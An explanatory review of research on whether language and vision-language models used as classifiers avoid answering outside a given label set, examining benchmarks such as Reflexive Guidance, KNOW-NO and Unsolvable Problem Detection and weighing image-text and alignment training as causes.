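# Do language-model classifiers avoid categories missing from the prompt, and does alignment training cause it?

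## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A language model can work as a classifier without any training for the particular task. The user lists categories in the prompt, adds an image or a piece of text, and asks which category fits. The list is called the *label set*, and it may not contain the right answer. Suppose the image shows a donut, and the label set includes "bagel" but not "donut". The model can answer "bagel", answer that nothing on the list fits, or answer "donut" even though it isn't on the list.

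Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024), in *Reflexive Guidance*, report that a vision-language model (one that takes in both images and text) classified a donut as "bagel". When they added labels that the model had suggested from the picture, it answered "chocolate dipped donut". From their wider results, they concluded that such models tend to "avoid generating responses that fall outside the given prompt categories". They suggested two possible causes, training on matched image-text pairs and later training to align the model with human preferences, but tested neither.

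Suppose a model is asked to label a picture of a donut, and the label set includes "bagel" but not "donut". "Donut" is then an *out-of-prompt category*, a term that covers any category missing from the label set, including wrong ones such as "tractor". Answering "bagel" is an *invalid forced choice*, which means choosing a listed label when none is right. A *rejection option* is an explicit way to say that no listed label fits, such as "none of the above" or the word ABSTAIN. The picture is an *out-of-distribution (OOD) input*, which here means only that its true category is missing from the label set. Elsewhere the phrase usually means that an input is unlike the training data. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) defines it by the label set instead, which is the only workable definition for models trained on much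 of the web. Under this definition, the picture is OOD even if the training data included many donuts.

### Models that score and models that write

A *contrastive model* scores how well an image and a text match, and generates no text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known one, CLIP. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector. CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 images with their captions. Training raised the cosine similarity (closeness in direction) between the vectors for each image and its own caption, and lowered it for the roughly one billion mismatched pairs in the same batch.

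To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with every label on the list, usually wrapped in a sentence such as "A photo of a bagel." If s(i) is the similarity between the picture and label i, then label i receives the share

p(i) = exp(s(i)/τ) / Σ exp(s(j)/τ),

where the sum runs over every label j on the list and τ, the temperature, sets how much small differences count. The shares add up to 1, and the label with the largest share wins.

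So some label always gets the largest share. In a made-up example, a picture has a similarity of 0.26 to "bagel", 0.16 to "bicycle" and 0.15 to "lamp". With a temperature of 0.01, "bagel" gets more than 99.9% of the total. Adding "donut" at 0.30 cuts the share of "bagel" to about 2%, even though the picture and its similarity to "bagel" haven't changed. The 99.9% meant only that "bagel" describes the picture better than "bicycle" or "lamp" does.

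Ming and colleagues give the example of a tree classified as a bird. Their remedy is to reject the whole list if the largest share falls below a threshold λ. They choose λ so that most images that do belong to a listed category (say 95%) are accepted, and they mostly use a temperature of 1, which keeps the shares from concentrating on one label as they do in the bagel example. Someone has to add this threshold to the model and set its value. Without it, CLIP risks making what *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls "blind predictions". A contrastive model with no threshold can only choose from the listed labels, so it isn't showing any meaningful reluctance when it labels a donut "bagel".

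A *generative vision-language model* takes an image and a text query and writes an answer, so it can name a class that isn't on the list it was given. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes two ways to use such a model as a classifier. In the closed-world setting, the query contains the list of classes. In the open-world setting, the query only asks what type of object is in the image. Including the list changes the query but not the set of possible outputs, so the model can still write "donut" unless the operator blocks every word not on the list while the model is writing. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found that models given long lists answered off the list, even against explicit instructions, often enough that they built a correction for it.

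Text-only language models have the same options. A model given an article about a chess tournament and the labels "football", "tennis" and "politics" can pick "politics", reject the list or write "chess". This parallel makes the hypothesis about causes testable, because a text-only model has had no image-text training.

### The stages of training

In *pretraining*, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. A model that has only been pretrained is a *base model*. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step of training for a family of text-only models, whose checkpoints (copies saved after each stage) are public. The models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then on another 100 billion in a "midtraining" stage, chosen to strengthen maths, code and question answering. The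 midtraining mix deliberately included instruction data, so the released "base" model has already seen some, which blurs any comparison between "before" and "after" alignment training.

*Image-text training* turns a language model into a vision-language model. Much of the training data is web images paired with the text that appeared beside them, which *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) describes as often noisy, ungrammatical or too brief. How much of the model this stage changes depends on the recipe. In LLaVA, according to *Towards Fine-Grained Recognition with Large Visual Language Models* (2025), the first step trains only a projection, the component that converts image features into something the language model can use. The language model stays frozen, so any bias learned from the pairs at that step must be in the projection. The recipe in *MOSS-VL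 Technical Report* (2026) also starts with a frozen language model, on captions and text read from images, but then trains the full model on several hundred billion more tokens. The pairs are much more likely to change how the model answers when the full model is trained.

*Alignment training* covers instruction tuning and preference training. *Instruction tuning*, which many papers call supervised fine-tuning or SFT, trains the model to imitate good answers to example instructions. *Preference training* comes next and pushes the model towards answers that people prefer, or that a model of their judgements scores highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns to prefer the better of two candidate answers (Laubrock 2026, *Represented but misread*). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a model of people's judgements and then trains the language model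 to score well on it.

The terms "alignment" and "reinforcement learning" do not always refer to training on human preferences. The developers of MOSS-VL call their first image stage "Vision-Language Alignment", but they mean fitting images to text, so that stage belongs with the image-text explanation. Reinforcement learning can use other rewards, and the last stage of Olmo 3 includes rewards for answers that a program can verify. Some models' training also combines several aims. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists fine-tuning, distillation from a stronger model and reinforcement learning, with alignment to human preferences as one goal of the whole pipeline. A vision-language model is not necessarily trained on preferences, since the MOSS-VL training table has no preference stage.

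### Three claims in one

The hypothesis bundles three statements that need separate evidence.

The simplest claim is that generative models often make invalid forced choices, even when they could reject the list or answer outside it. Testing this requires inputs whose correct label is missing from the list and a prompt that allows those other answers. If the instructions require a label from the list, a model that answers "bagel" is just following them.

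Next, the behaviour is a reluctance and not an inability. Perhaps the model took the donut for a bagel. Then it avoided nothing; it made a mistake, and it would have made the same mistake with no list at all. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology that Laubrock applies to language models, has a measure for each possibility. Let H be the share of inputs *without* a right label on which the model rejects the list, and F the share of inputs *with* a right label on which it rejects the list anyway. With z as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

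d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

*Sensitivity* (d′) measures how well the model separates the two kinds of input. The *criterion* (c) measures how much evidence it needs before it rejects the whole list, and a higher value means more reluctance. (The word carries no suggestion about feelings.)

Two models could each reject half of the lists that lack the right label but differ in F, the rate at which they reject good lists. F could be 1% for Model A and 30% for Model B.

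| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 1% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| Model B | 50% | 30% | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Both models make an invalid forced choice on half the donut pictures, so they look identical on those pictures alone. Only Model A fits the hypothesis, because it distinguishes the situations well but is biased against rejecting, whereas Model B can barely distinguish them.

A low d′ describes a model's answers, so it doesn't show what the model has encoded. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on the internal states of language models, and these separated human-written from AI-written texts well, while the models' own answers did not. A model could likewise encode "donut" and still write "bagel". The changed answer in the example from Kim and colleagues suggests this, but it is weak evidence of reluctance, because once "chocolate dipped donut" is on the list, the model no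 longer has to leave the list to be right.

The remaining claim is that image-text pairs or alignment training cause the behaviour. Kim and colleagues suggest that image-text pairs create a *positive bias*, a tendency to affirm that an offered label fits, whatever the input shows. They suggest that alignment reduces the model's *ability* to explore beyond the prompt. Read literally, the second suggestion describes an inability, which does not fit well with the claim that models "tend to avoid" such answers. Alignment training might raise the criterion, lower sensitivity, or do both, but only a raised criterion would make models more reluctant.

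### What each cause predicts

The image-text explanation is roughly that captioning models are trained on many images paired with matching text, and on few examples of wrong text marked as wrong. On this account, a model learns to treat any text that comes with an image, including a list of labels, as a description of that image. The bias should then appear during image-text training, before any instruction tuning, and should shrink if developers add mismatched pairs and train the model to identify them.

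CLIP's training never includes a case in which the right answer is missing, although most of the image-caption pairs it compares are mismatched. Every image in a batch has its own caption somewhere in that batch. Radford and colleagues liken each training step to a classification task with 32,768 classes and one example of each.

The alignment explanation is that people who write or rate answers favour those that follow the instructions and stay within the format, so the model learns that a listed label is the safe reply. Because this explanation doesn't involve images, text-only models should show the behaviour too, and it should grow from one checkpoint to the next during alignment training. A jump after instruction tuning would suggest that the example answers cause it, while a jump after DPO or RLHF would suggest that the preferences do.

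If each cause were the *only* source, the predictions would be these:

| Model | Image-text pairs the only source | Alignment training the only source |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only, base | absent | absent |
| Text-only, after alignment training | absent | present |
| Vision-language, before alignment training | present | absent |
| Vision-language, after alignment training | present | present |

Testing a finished vision-language assistant can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that it will avoid categories missing from the prompt. Text-only models are the easiest to check, and Olmo 3 has the checkpoints needed. If text-only base models already avoid these categories, neither proposed cause can be the only one.

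Vision-language models without alignment training are harder to find, because many developers add image input to a language model that has already been through some alignment training. One version of LLaVA-NeXT, for instance, uses Vicuna, a language model tuned on conversations. In *LoopVL* (2026), by contrast, the developers pretrain their own language model, add image input to form LoopVL-Base, and only then begin fine-tuning.

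A text-only model that avoids out-of-prompt categories would refute the claim that image-text pairs are the only source of this behaviour, but not the claim that they are one source among several. Testing the second claim requires measuring how much more often models show the behaviour after training on images, with everything else held as equal as possible.

### What positive bias is not

"Positive bias" means a tendency to answer "yes". A model with this bias leans towards "yes" when asked whether the donut picture shows a bagel, and also when asked whether it shows a bicycle. This differs from a bias towards favourable sentiment. A classifier that reads a lukewarm film review as praise has a sentiment problem, and so perhaps does an assistant that flatters its users, but neither necessarily tends to affirm whatever label it is offered. A model can also show positive bias while giving an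 unfavourable answer, as when it calls a healthy leaf "diseased" because the prompt offered that label.

Refusal on safety grounds is the other source of confusion, especially since people associate it with alignment training. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, all three proprietary models declined to answer about harmful or inappropriate images, and none of the open-source models did. Such a refusal is not a judgment about whether the labels fit, so counting it as a rejection of the list overstates how readily the model rejects lists. Excluding refusals is also a problem, because it changes the sample of images.

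## The experiment that gave rise to the hypothesis

Kim and colleagues mainly wanted to measure and improve how well vision-language models notice that the right label is missing. Explaining why models fail was secondary. They tested three proprietary models (GPT-4o, Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and several open-source ones, including the 26- and 76-billion-parameter versions of InternVL2.

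Most of their results come from ImageNet200, a benchmark with 200 classes, such as "bagel", "pig" and "spider web". The main comparison used 2,200 in-list images, which belong to one of the 200 classes, and 20,831 OOD images. To save money, they tested their improved method on a smaller sample of 400 in-list and 3,770 OOD images.

### The prompt and the score

Each prompt listed the 200 classes plus a rejection option, "none of these classes". Kim and colleagues told the model to choose only from these 201 options and to give each option a confidence between 0 and 100. They told it to choose the rejection option if it couldn't classify the image into any listed class, wasn't sure, or thought the image needed some other class. A rejection could therefore mean that the right label was missing or only that the model couldn't tell. The prompt also included two sample answers, one of which chose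 the rejection option. When given only one sample, models tended to copy it whatever the image showed.

To get an OOD score, they converted the stated confidences into shares with the formula that CLIP applies to similarities, including the rejection option in the total. The score was the largest share that any listed class received, and a low score marked the image as OOD. Most scores were 0% or 100%, because models usually put all their confidence on one class. The formula also exaggerates any remaining differences. At a temperature of 1, a class that leads another by ten points gets about 22,000 times the other's share.

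The main performance measure is AUROC, the chance that a random in-list image scores higher than a random OOD image (guessing gives 50%). GPT-4o reached 88.50%, InternVL2-76B 74.14% and InternVL2-26B 61.63%.

The other measure, the false positive rate, is easier to misread. It is the share of OOD images that pass as in-list when the threshold is set low enough to accept 95% of in-list images. For InternVL2-76B it was 100% in the main comparison but 44.46% in the smaller sample. When scores are all-or-nothing, a tiny change in them can produce a gap this large. If slightly more than 5% of in-list images score 0, the threshold has to drop to 0, and every image passes. The 100% therefore doesn't mean that the model gave every OOD image a listed label.

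### Adding the model's own suggestions

The improved method, Reflexive Guidance (ReGuide), has two stages. First, the model is shown the image and asked to suggest 20 categories that look similar to it and 20 that look dissimilar or come from another domain, without repeating any listed class. A second prompt adds these suggestions to the 200 classes and the rejection option, and the model classifies the image again. Choosing either a suggested category or "none of these classes" counts as recognising that the image is OOD.

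Kim and colleagues report how often each model assigned an OOD image to something other than one of the 200 classes:

| Model | Original list | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B | 26.88% (601 of 2,236) | 89.13% (2,651 of 2,974) |
| InternVL2-76B | 55.54% (2,039 of 3,671) | 91.07% (3,297 of 3,620) |
| GPT-4o | 83.92% (2,751 of 3,278) | 95.97% (2,885 of 3,006) |

The denominators differ because they discarded answers that broke the format or the rules, so each row compares two somewhat different sets of images. For InternVL2-76B this hardly matters. Even if all its discarded answers had been rejections before and none had been afterwards, its share would still have risen from 57% to 87%. Under the same worst-case assumption, GPT-4o's share would have fallen from 86% to 77%. But on the 1,430 images for which every model gave a usable answer in both conditions, GPT-4o's AUROC rose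 from 88.62% to 93.90%.

The figures for InternVL2-26B are less reliable. With the original list, 41% of the answers on OOD images were unusable. With suggestions, the published counts are inconsistent. They give 3,592 usable answers, 2,974 of them on OOD images, which leaves 618 answers for in-list images when the sample had only 400 such images. The false positive rate of about 10% still suggests that 89.13% is roughly right.

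### From the numbers to the hypothesis

The reasoning seems to be that a model that can suggest "chocolate dipped donut" from a picture has recognised the donut. Its ability to recognise images was the same in both runs, so something else must have kept it from going beyond the list in the first run.

Kim and colleagues offer their two causes very tentatively. Models "may have developed a form of positive bias" from image-text pairs, or have lost some ability to explore, "possibly due to human alignment processes". They suggest this in the introduction and don't return to it in the conclusion. They didn't test either cause, which would have required them to compare a model before and after alignment training, or change the image-text data and train again.

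The first run also does not show whether models avoid naming categories missing from the prompt when they are free to name them. The prompt forbade unlisted categories, so a model that obeyed it could not answer "donut". Its only correct answer was "none of these classes", which was in the prompt. The first run therefore measures reluctance to use a rejection option.

The second run also made the task easier, because it often put a right answer on the list. A model with no aversion to leaving the list would produce much the same numbers if it always picked the best description on offer, because "none of these classes" doesn't describe any picture. One control rules out the possibility that any 40 extra labels would have helped. When GPT-4o suggested extra labels from the class names alone, InternVL2-26B's AUROC rose only from 63.11% to 65.88%. When InternVL2-26B suggested labels from each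 image itself, its AUROC reached 93.19%. So the added labels have to fit the picture, which we would expect from either reluctance or best-description matching.

One of GPT-4o's answers doesn't fit either explanation neatly. It called a yellowhammer a "goldfinch" when given the original list, but answered "none of these classes" when the list also included its own suggestions, such as "bunting", "finch" and "canary". Adding labels it didn't choose still changed its judgement of the original ones.

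### Evidence of reluctance in the same figures

Calculating the criterion also requires F, the share of in-list images for which a model rejects the list. Kim and colleagues don't report F, but their other figures determine it for InternVL2-26B, whose scores on the original list were all 0 or 100%. With only two possible scores, and ties counting as half,

AUROC = ½ (1 + H − F),

where H is the share of OOD images rejected. An AUROC of 63.11% and an H of 26.88% give an F of about 0.65%, or 2 of the 308 in-list images with usable answers. Scores for InternVL2-76B were almost all 0 or 100% too, and the same calculation gives 19 of 385.

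| Model | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B | 26.88% | 0.65% | 1.87 | 1.55 |
| InternVL2-76B | 55.54% | 4.94% | 1.79 | 0.76 |

The two models have nearly the same sensitivity, but the smaller one needs much more evidence before it rejects the list. This supports reluctance better than the donut or the headline percentages do. The result is still fragile, because the smaller model's F depends on two images. With seven, d′ would be about 1.4 and c about 1.3, which is still a high criterion. The discarded answers could also have changed the result. The calculation doesn't show what causes the reluctance. The two versions use different language models, InternLM2 and Llama 3, so even the difference between them may not be due to size.

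### Results that count against the hypothesis

The most direct evidence against models avoiding out-of-prompt categories comes from an early version of the prompt, which listed only the 200 classes and offered no rejection option. Given OOD images, models often answered outside the list, either naming the true category or declining to use any of the labels. Kim and colleagues treated this as "unintended behavior" and added the rejection option to deal with it, but they don't report how often it happened.

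With the rejection option explained but no further guidelines or sample answers, InternVL2-76B still named unlisted classes in 201 of 4,170 answers. The full prompt cut this to 79. In the main comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named unlisted classes 1,940 times in 23,031 answers, despite the explicit ban. Kim and colleagues counted all of these as failures and discarded them, so the final percentages leave out the answers that would count most clearly against the hypothesis. Their breakdown of failures doesn't cover InternVL2-26B, the model with the most striking before-and-after result.

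The behaviour also depends heavily on how similar the image is to a listed class. In the smaller sample, InternVL2-26B rejected the list for 71% of images from Textures, a set of surface patterns, and 62% of those from iNaturalist, a set of species photographs. It did so for under 6% of images from SSB-Hard, which has classes such as "softball" and "boar" that are similar to listed ones. SSB-Hard supplied more than half of the OOD images, so it greatly lowers the overall rejection rate. A bias towards affirming labels whatever the image shows should have produced a lower rejection rate on Textures. A high criterion for rejecting the list can explain the pattern, but so can difficulty telling similar things apart.

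The false positive rate was also much lower when the list of classes was shorter. InternVL2-26B's rate was 4.77% on CIFAR10, which has ten broad classes, compared with 75.95% on ImageNet200. Much of the difference is because most of the OOD images for CIFAR10 are pictures of digits, which resemble none of the ten classes. But even on OOD images from CIFAR100, the set closest to those classes, the rate was only 22.65%. The model's training was the same in both cases, so that training doesn't make the model avoid unlisted categories at a fixed rate.

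Comparing models also gives the alignment explanation little support. If alignment training made models reluctant to reject, we might expect commercial assistants to do badly, yet GPT-4o rejected the list far more often than either version of InternVL2. Kim and colleagues describe the proprietary models as more conservative, often declining to answer when unsure. The comparison is weak evidence because the models also differ in size, data and other ways. The results are also mixed, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AUROC of 73.69% was slightly below InternVL2-76B's.

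LLaVA-v1.6 made the opposite mistake. It labelled most in-list images OOD, and its accuracy on them was 2.45%. Its explanations suggest that it recognised the broad category but then failed to find that word on the list. Shown a junco, which was on the list, it described the image as a bird and concluded that a bird did not belong to any of the 200 classes. On CIFAR10, where "bird" is a class, its accuracy was 83.51%. LLaVA-v1.6 had been through image-text training and instruction tuning, so those stages don't reliably make a model choose a listed class over OOD.

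Kim and colleagues attribute some of the poor results, particularly those of LLaVA-v1.6 and GLM-4v, to weak image interpretation. They also found that GPT-4o described images in finer detail than InternVL2-26B did, and they link this to GPT-4o's better OOD detection. Limited ability is therefore an alternative to reluctance as an explanation for the results. Some apparent errors may also not be errors. InternVL2-26B labelled a photograph of a spider in its web "spider web", which was on the list and plainly visible. The benchmark counts this as an invalid forced choice because the official label is the species of spider.

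### The order of the labels

Kim and colleagues also changed the order of the 200 classes for InternVL2-26B. They had GPT-4o sort the classes into groups such as birds, vehicles and musical instruments, then moved the group that contained the right answer to the start or the end of the list. Putting that group first improved accuracy and AUROC. Putting it last, or shuffling the whole list, made both worse than they were with the original order.

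They infer that the model favours labels that come early, and suggest that captions are responsible. In the image-text data used to train InternVL2-26B, words for the objects in a picture mostly come near the beginning of the text, so the model may have learned to give early words more weight. This image-text explanation has a specific mechanism, but it's another conjecture. One could test it by giving the same reordered lists to a text-only model, with written descriptions in place of the images. If early labels still had an advantage, captions couldn't be the only reason.

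The experiment has little bearing on whether the model answers outside the list. For in-list images, the correct group was placed either first or last. OOD images have no correct group to move, so their lists were in random order in both conditions. The difference between the conditions must therefore come almost entirely from the in-list images, and it shows that position affects how easily the model finds a label that is in the list.

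### Later work

Two papers from 2026 deal with related behaviour without testing either cause. In *MMOOC*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images, and scored how often and how sensibly the models declined. On multiple-choice questions, the open model Gemma-4-26B beat all five proprietary models in every category, and GPT-4o beat the much newer Claude Opus 4.6. The advantage that proprietary models had in 2024 evidently does not hold in general. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned three small models to handle such questions better. Training on good answers made all three decline more appropriately, and DPO helped less. Alignment training can therefore reduce this kind of failure when designed to do so, but this does not settle whether ordinary alignment training causes it.

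Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, used a version of LLaVA to propose categories outside a label set. When they showed it an image from a listed class, its proposals stayed close to that image, and they concluded that the image was restricting how widely the model explored what it knew. Kim and colleagues attribute a similar-sounding loss of the "ability to explore" to alignment, but here the restriction came from the image. When Xu and colleagues replaced it with a generated image of something unrelated to the list, the same model proposed more distant categories without retraining.

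## Building a test in which the right label is missing

The in-list and OOD images that Kim and colleagues used also differ in difficulty, which makes the scores hard to compare. A better test has the model classify the same item twice, first with the right label in the list and then without it. If the model still picks a label from the list the second time, it has made an invalid forced choice on an item it may well be able to classify correctly.

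Hanzi Xu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed*, built a benchmark of this kind, KNOW-NO, from three text tasks:

- MC-TEST has 1,000 questions about stories for young children, with four answers each.
- BANK-77 has 1,000 short messages from bank customers, which the model must sort into 77 intents such as "pending_card_payment".
- EQUINFER has 1,049 passages from language-processing papers, each with an equation cut out. The model must choose the missing equation from four candidates.

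In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) built the image counterpart from MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. Their 2025 revision added newer models such as GPT-4o.

### Choosing items that the model can answer

If a model can't answer a question even with the right answer listed, a wrong choice after the deletion shows only that it can't answer the question. Miyai and colleagues had this problem with MMMU, a set of expert-level questions about images. With every answer listed, LLaVA-OneVision-7B got 23.5% right and InternVL2-8B 24.4%. Scores after the deletion were too low to compare prompts meaningfully, so they left MMMU out of the benchmark. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) use a stricter remedy by also reporting results on only the questions that the model answered correctly in every run before the deletion.

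A test about images also needs questions that depend on the image. Miyai and colleagues dropped 13% of MMBench's questions, mostly because text-only GPT-4 could answer them. They also dropped questions with only two options, because deleting the right answer would leave only one, and removed existing options such as "None of these options are correct".

A less obvious problem with EQUINFER is that its filtering probably put GPT-4o at a disadvantage. GPT-4 wrote the wrong equations, and an item stayed in the set only if GPT-4-Turbo missed the flaw in at least one of them. Hanzi Xu and colleagues then tested GPT-4o (their tables call it GPT-4), a close relative of GPT-4-Turbo. With the right equation on the list, GPT-4o scored 44.71% and Claude 3 Opus 55.39%, although GPT-4o was slightly ahead on both other tasks. GPT-4o's EQUINFER results are therefore weak evidence of how it treats an ordinary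 list.

Public datasets may also have been in a model's training data. To check BANK-77 for this, Hanzi Xu and colleagues replaced the underscores in the labels with hyphens and deleted the right label again. Of the five models, only Llama 3 still wrote labels with underscores. Its training data probably included the dataset, so when it produced a deleted label, the label may have come from a memorized list.

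### What stays on the list

Deleting one label leaves the near misses in place, and they matter a great deal. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* separates three ways in which a question can go wrong:

- In *absent answer detection* (820 questions), the right answer is gone but the other options still suit the question.
- In *incompatible answer set detection* (919 questions), the options come from some other question and have nothing to do with this one.
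- In *incompatible visual question detection* (356 questions), the question doesn't fit the image, for instance because it asks about an object that isn't there.

Lists of unrelated options are a useful control, because if a model can't reject even those, near misses don't explain the failure. But a tester who uses only random labels will conclude that models rarely choose a wrong label when the right one is missing. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) compared the two kinds of list in text tasks. When the wrong choices were random, the models picked "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time. When the wrong choices were the item's own distractors, they picked it 79% to 88% of the time on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and 7% to 37% on ECtHR, a set of human-rights cases.

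A near miss may also be a correct answer, so someone has to check the options. Miyai and colleagues had two annotators review every question, and the lead author verified the result. For example, they threw out a question about the relationship between some people in a picture because deleting "Friends" left "Colleagues", which could also be right. Even random lists needed checking, since "Happiness" can pass as a caption for a picture of someone holding flowers. These checks can remove many questions. Kim and Jung cut a set of 400 general-knowledge questions to 340, and human reviewers cut EQUINFER from 1,449 items to 1,049.

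### Is the BANK-77 result real?

Hanzi Xu and colleagues describe no such check for BANK-77, the dataset with their most dramatic result. GPT-4o chose the official intent for 69.40% of the messages when that intent was on the list. After the intent was deleted, the model gave an acceptable answer to 1.83%, 6.17% or 1.60% of them, depending on the prompt.

Overlapping intents must account for some of this. For the message "An unauthorized payment is in my app", the list includes "card_payment_not_recognised". If that label is deleted, any remaining label about fraud or a compromised card would be a reasonable choice, but the benchmark would count it as a failure. Before anything was deleted, GPT-4o also chose a different label from the official one on roughly three messages in ten. In those cases, deleting the official label usually leaves the label GPT-4o chose on the list, so there is no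 reason to expect a rejection.

But overlap would have to be nearly universal to explain the whole drop. GPT-4o scored 6.17% with the best of the three prompts. If it rejects a list of wrong intents as readily as it rejected wrong answers on MC-TEST, about 80% of the time, then at least 92% of the messages must have had a defensible label on the list, which is hard to believe. The 80% may be too high, though, since ruling out 76 similar intents is harder than ruling out three answers about a children's story.

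So the near-total failure on BANK-77 probably reflects a mixture of defensible answers, difficulty and some real bias against rejecting the list, in unknown proportions. Human scores would help separate these causes, because if people also kept choosing from the remaining 76 labels, the label set would be at fault. But Hanzi Xu and colleagues collected human scores only for MC-TEST.

### What the prompt says about rejection

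The tester must next decide whether and how to tell the model that it may reject the list. KNOW-NO tries adding "none-of-them" as an option, leaving it off the list but instructing the model to return "none-of-them" if nothing is correct, and not mentioning it at all. The scores below are percentages of acceptable answers.

| Model and task | Right label listed | Deleted, "none-of-them" as an option | Deleted, "none-of-them" in the instruction | Deleted, not mentioned |
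|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MC-TEST | 98.67 | 80.17 | 80.40 | 41.30 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MC-TEST | 98.26 | 49.83 | 62.17 | 60.30 |
| Llama 3 8B, MC-TEST | 94.23 | 43.10 | 3.83 | 50.10 |
| Mistral 7B, MC-TEST | 87.53 | 39.97 | 30.27 | 33.60 |
| People, MC-TEST | 100 | 96 | 97 | 93 |
| GPT-4o, BANK-77 | 69.40 | 1.83 | 6.17 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o, EQUINFER | 44.71 | 1.91 | 2.86 | 0.0 |

The human row comes from four people who each answered 25 questions per version, so a difference of three or four points means little. Still, people scored nearly as well without the hint, while GPT-4o's score halved.

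The last column partly measures obedience to the prompt, so its scores are weaker evidence of reluctance to reject the options than they appear. The prompt instructions were to return the correct option "without explanation" on MC-TEST and only a letter on EQUINFER. With the right letter gone and no rejection option, no answer that obeyed the EQUINFER prompt could be acceptable, and all five models scored exactly 0. The versions that mention "none-of-them" are a fairer test of reluctance, and GPT-4o still failed about a fifth of the MC-TEST questions in those versions.

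The exact wording of the instruction also matters. Kim and Jung tried three instructions on maths questions, using only questions that the model had consistently answered correctly. Gemini 3.0 Flash made invalid forced choices on 31.2% of them when the prompt stated only that wrong answers would lose points, and on 32.5% when it linked abstaining to uncertainty. The figure fell to 9.1% when the prompt said to abstain if no listed option was valid. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points made almost no difference. The uncertainty wording may fail because the model has worked out the answer and so isn't uncertain, even though that answer isn't listed.

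Some models also seem to misinterpret the rejection option. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) describes models that calculated correctly, didn't find the result on the list, and then recalculated repeatedly until they matched a listed number instead of choosing "None of the above" or "Something else". This happened in about 29% of Gemma's multiple-choice answers and 14% of Llama's. The option's position on the list seems to matter less. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about videos with "None of the above" in each of the four positions, and the failure remained.

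### Scoring the same items twice

KNOW-NO combines its results in a measure called OmniAccuracy. If A is accuracy with the right label listed, and A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the accuracies under the three prompts after the deletion, then

OmniAccuracy = ½ [A + (A₁ + A₂ + A₃)/3].

On MC-TEST, this score is 82.98% for GPT-4o and 97.67% for people, although the two look almost level on A alone. The score is a better summary than ordinary accuracy, but it doesn't show what went wrong, since a model that knows every answer but never rejects a list gets 50%, and so does a model that rejects every list.

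Miyai and colleagues avoid this with *dual accuracy*, the share of items the model gets right both with the answer listed and without it. Both of those imaginary models would score 0. But dual accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, so a low value may just mean that the questions were hard. It's best to publish the separate scores as well, since they are also used to calculate sensitivity and the criterion.

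Whichever measure the tester chooses, the prompt must be the same in both conditions, including any rejection option. KNOW-NO's main comparison breaks this rule, because "none-of-them" appears only after the deletion. On EQUINFER, Llama 3 scored 30.31% with the right equation listed and 38.90% with it deleted and "none-of-them" offered. When Hanzi Xu and colleagues ran 250 items with both the right equation and "none-of-them" on the list, Llama 3's accuracy fell from 30.31% to 15.30%. It apparently often chose "none-of-them" whether or not it was true, so its higher score after the deletion may not reflect an ability to spot missing answers. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed in the same check.

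The scorer also has to check the answer's text, not just its letter. When the right answer, "Rick", was deleted and only A to C were left, some models wrote "C. Rick", although C was "Stephanie". A program that checks only the letter would record that the model picked a wrong option, when it actually gave an answer outside the list. KNOW-NO counts such an answer as correct if the prompt didn't mention "none-of-them", and as wrong if it did. This inconsistency probably explains much of Llama 3's 3.83%, because the open models often ignored the "none-of-them" hint and supplied their own answer.

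### The image counterpart

Miyai and colleagues rotate the options and pass the model on a question only if it succeeds on every rotation. Under this strict rule, a model that rejected a list of three options 80% of the time would pass only about half the questions, if its answers to the rotations were independent. The researchers accept "none of the above", "I cannot answer" or the deleted answer as correct. The figures below are for questions whose correct answer was deleted, with a prompt that doesn't mention rejection.

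| Model | Right with the answer listed | Right with the answer deleted | Both (dual accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.2% | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| InternVL2-8B | 82.7% | 30.2% | 28.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 72.6% | 23.2% | 17.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 85.4% | 5.1% | 4.5% |

LLaVA-OneVision has the best score in the first column and the worst in the other two, so ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of how a model performs when the right answer is missing.

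The models also respond differently to worse mismatches. GPT-4o did better when the options were unrelated to the question (70.0%) and better still when the question didn't fit the image (90.2%), while LLaVA-OneVision stayed low, at 5.7% and 3.1%. LLaVA-OneVision looks much more like a case of the positive bias Kim and colleagues had in mind than GPT-4o does, because it keeps answering from the list even when the options are absurd. But this could equally be a habit of replying with one of the given letters, which may have nothing to do with images.

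GPT-4o got one question wrong even though it recognised the relationship shown in the picture. The question was about a spider and a fly, and the correct answer, "Predatory relationships", had been deleted from the options. GPT-4o wrote that the relationship was predatory, added that this was a type of competitive relationship, and chose "Competitive relationships".

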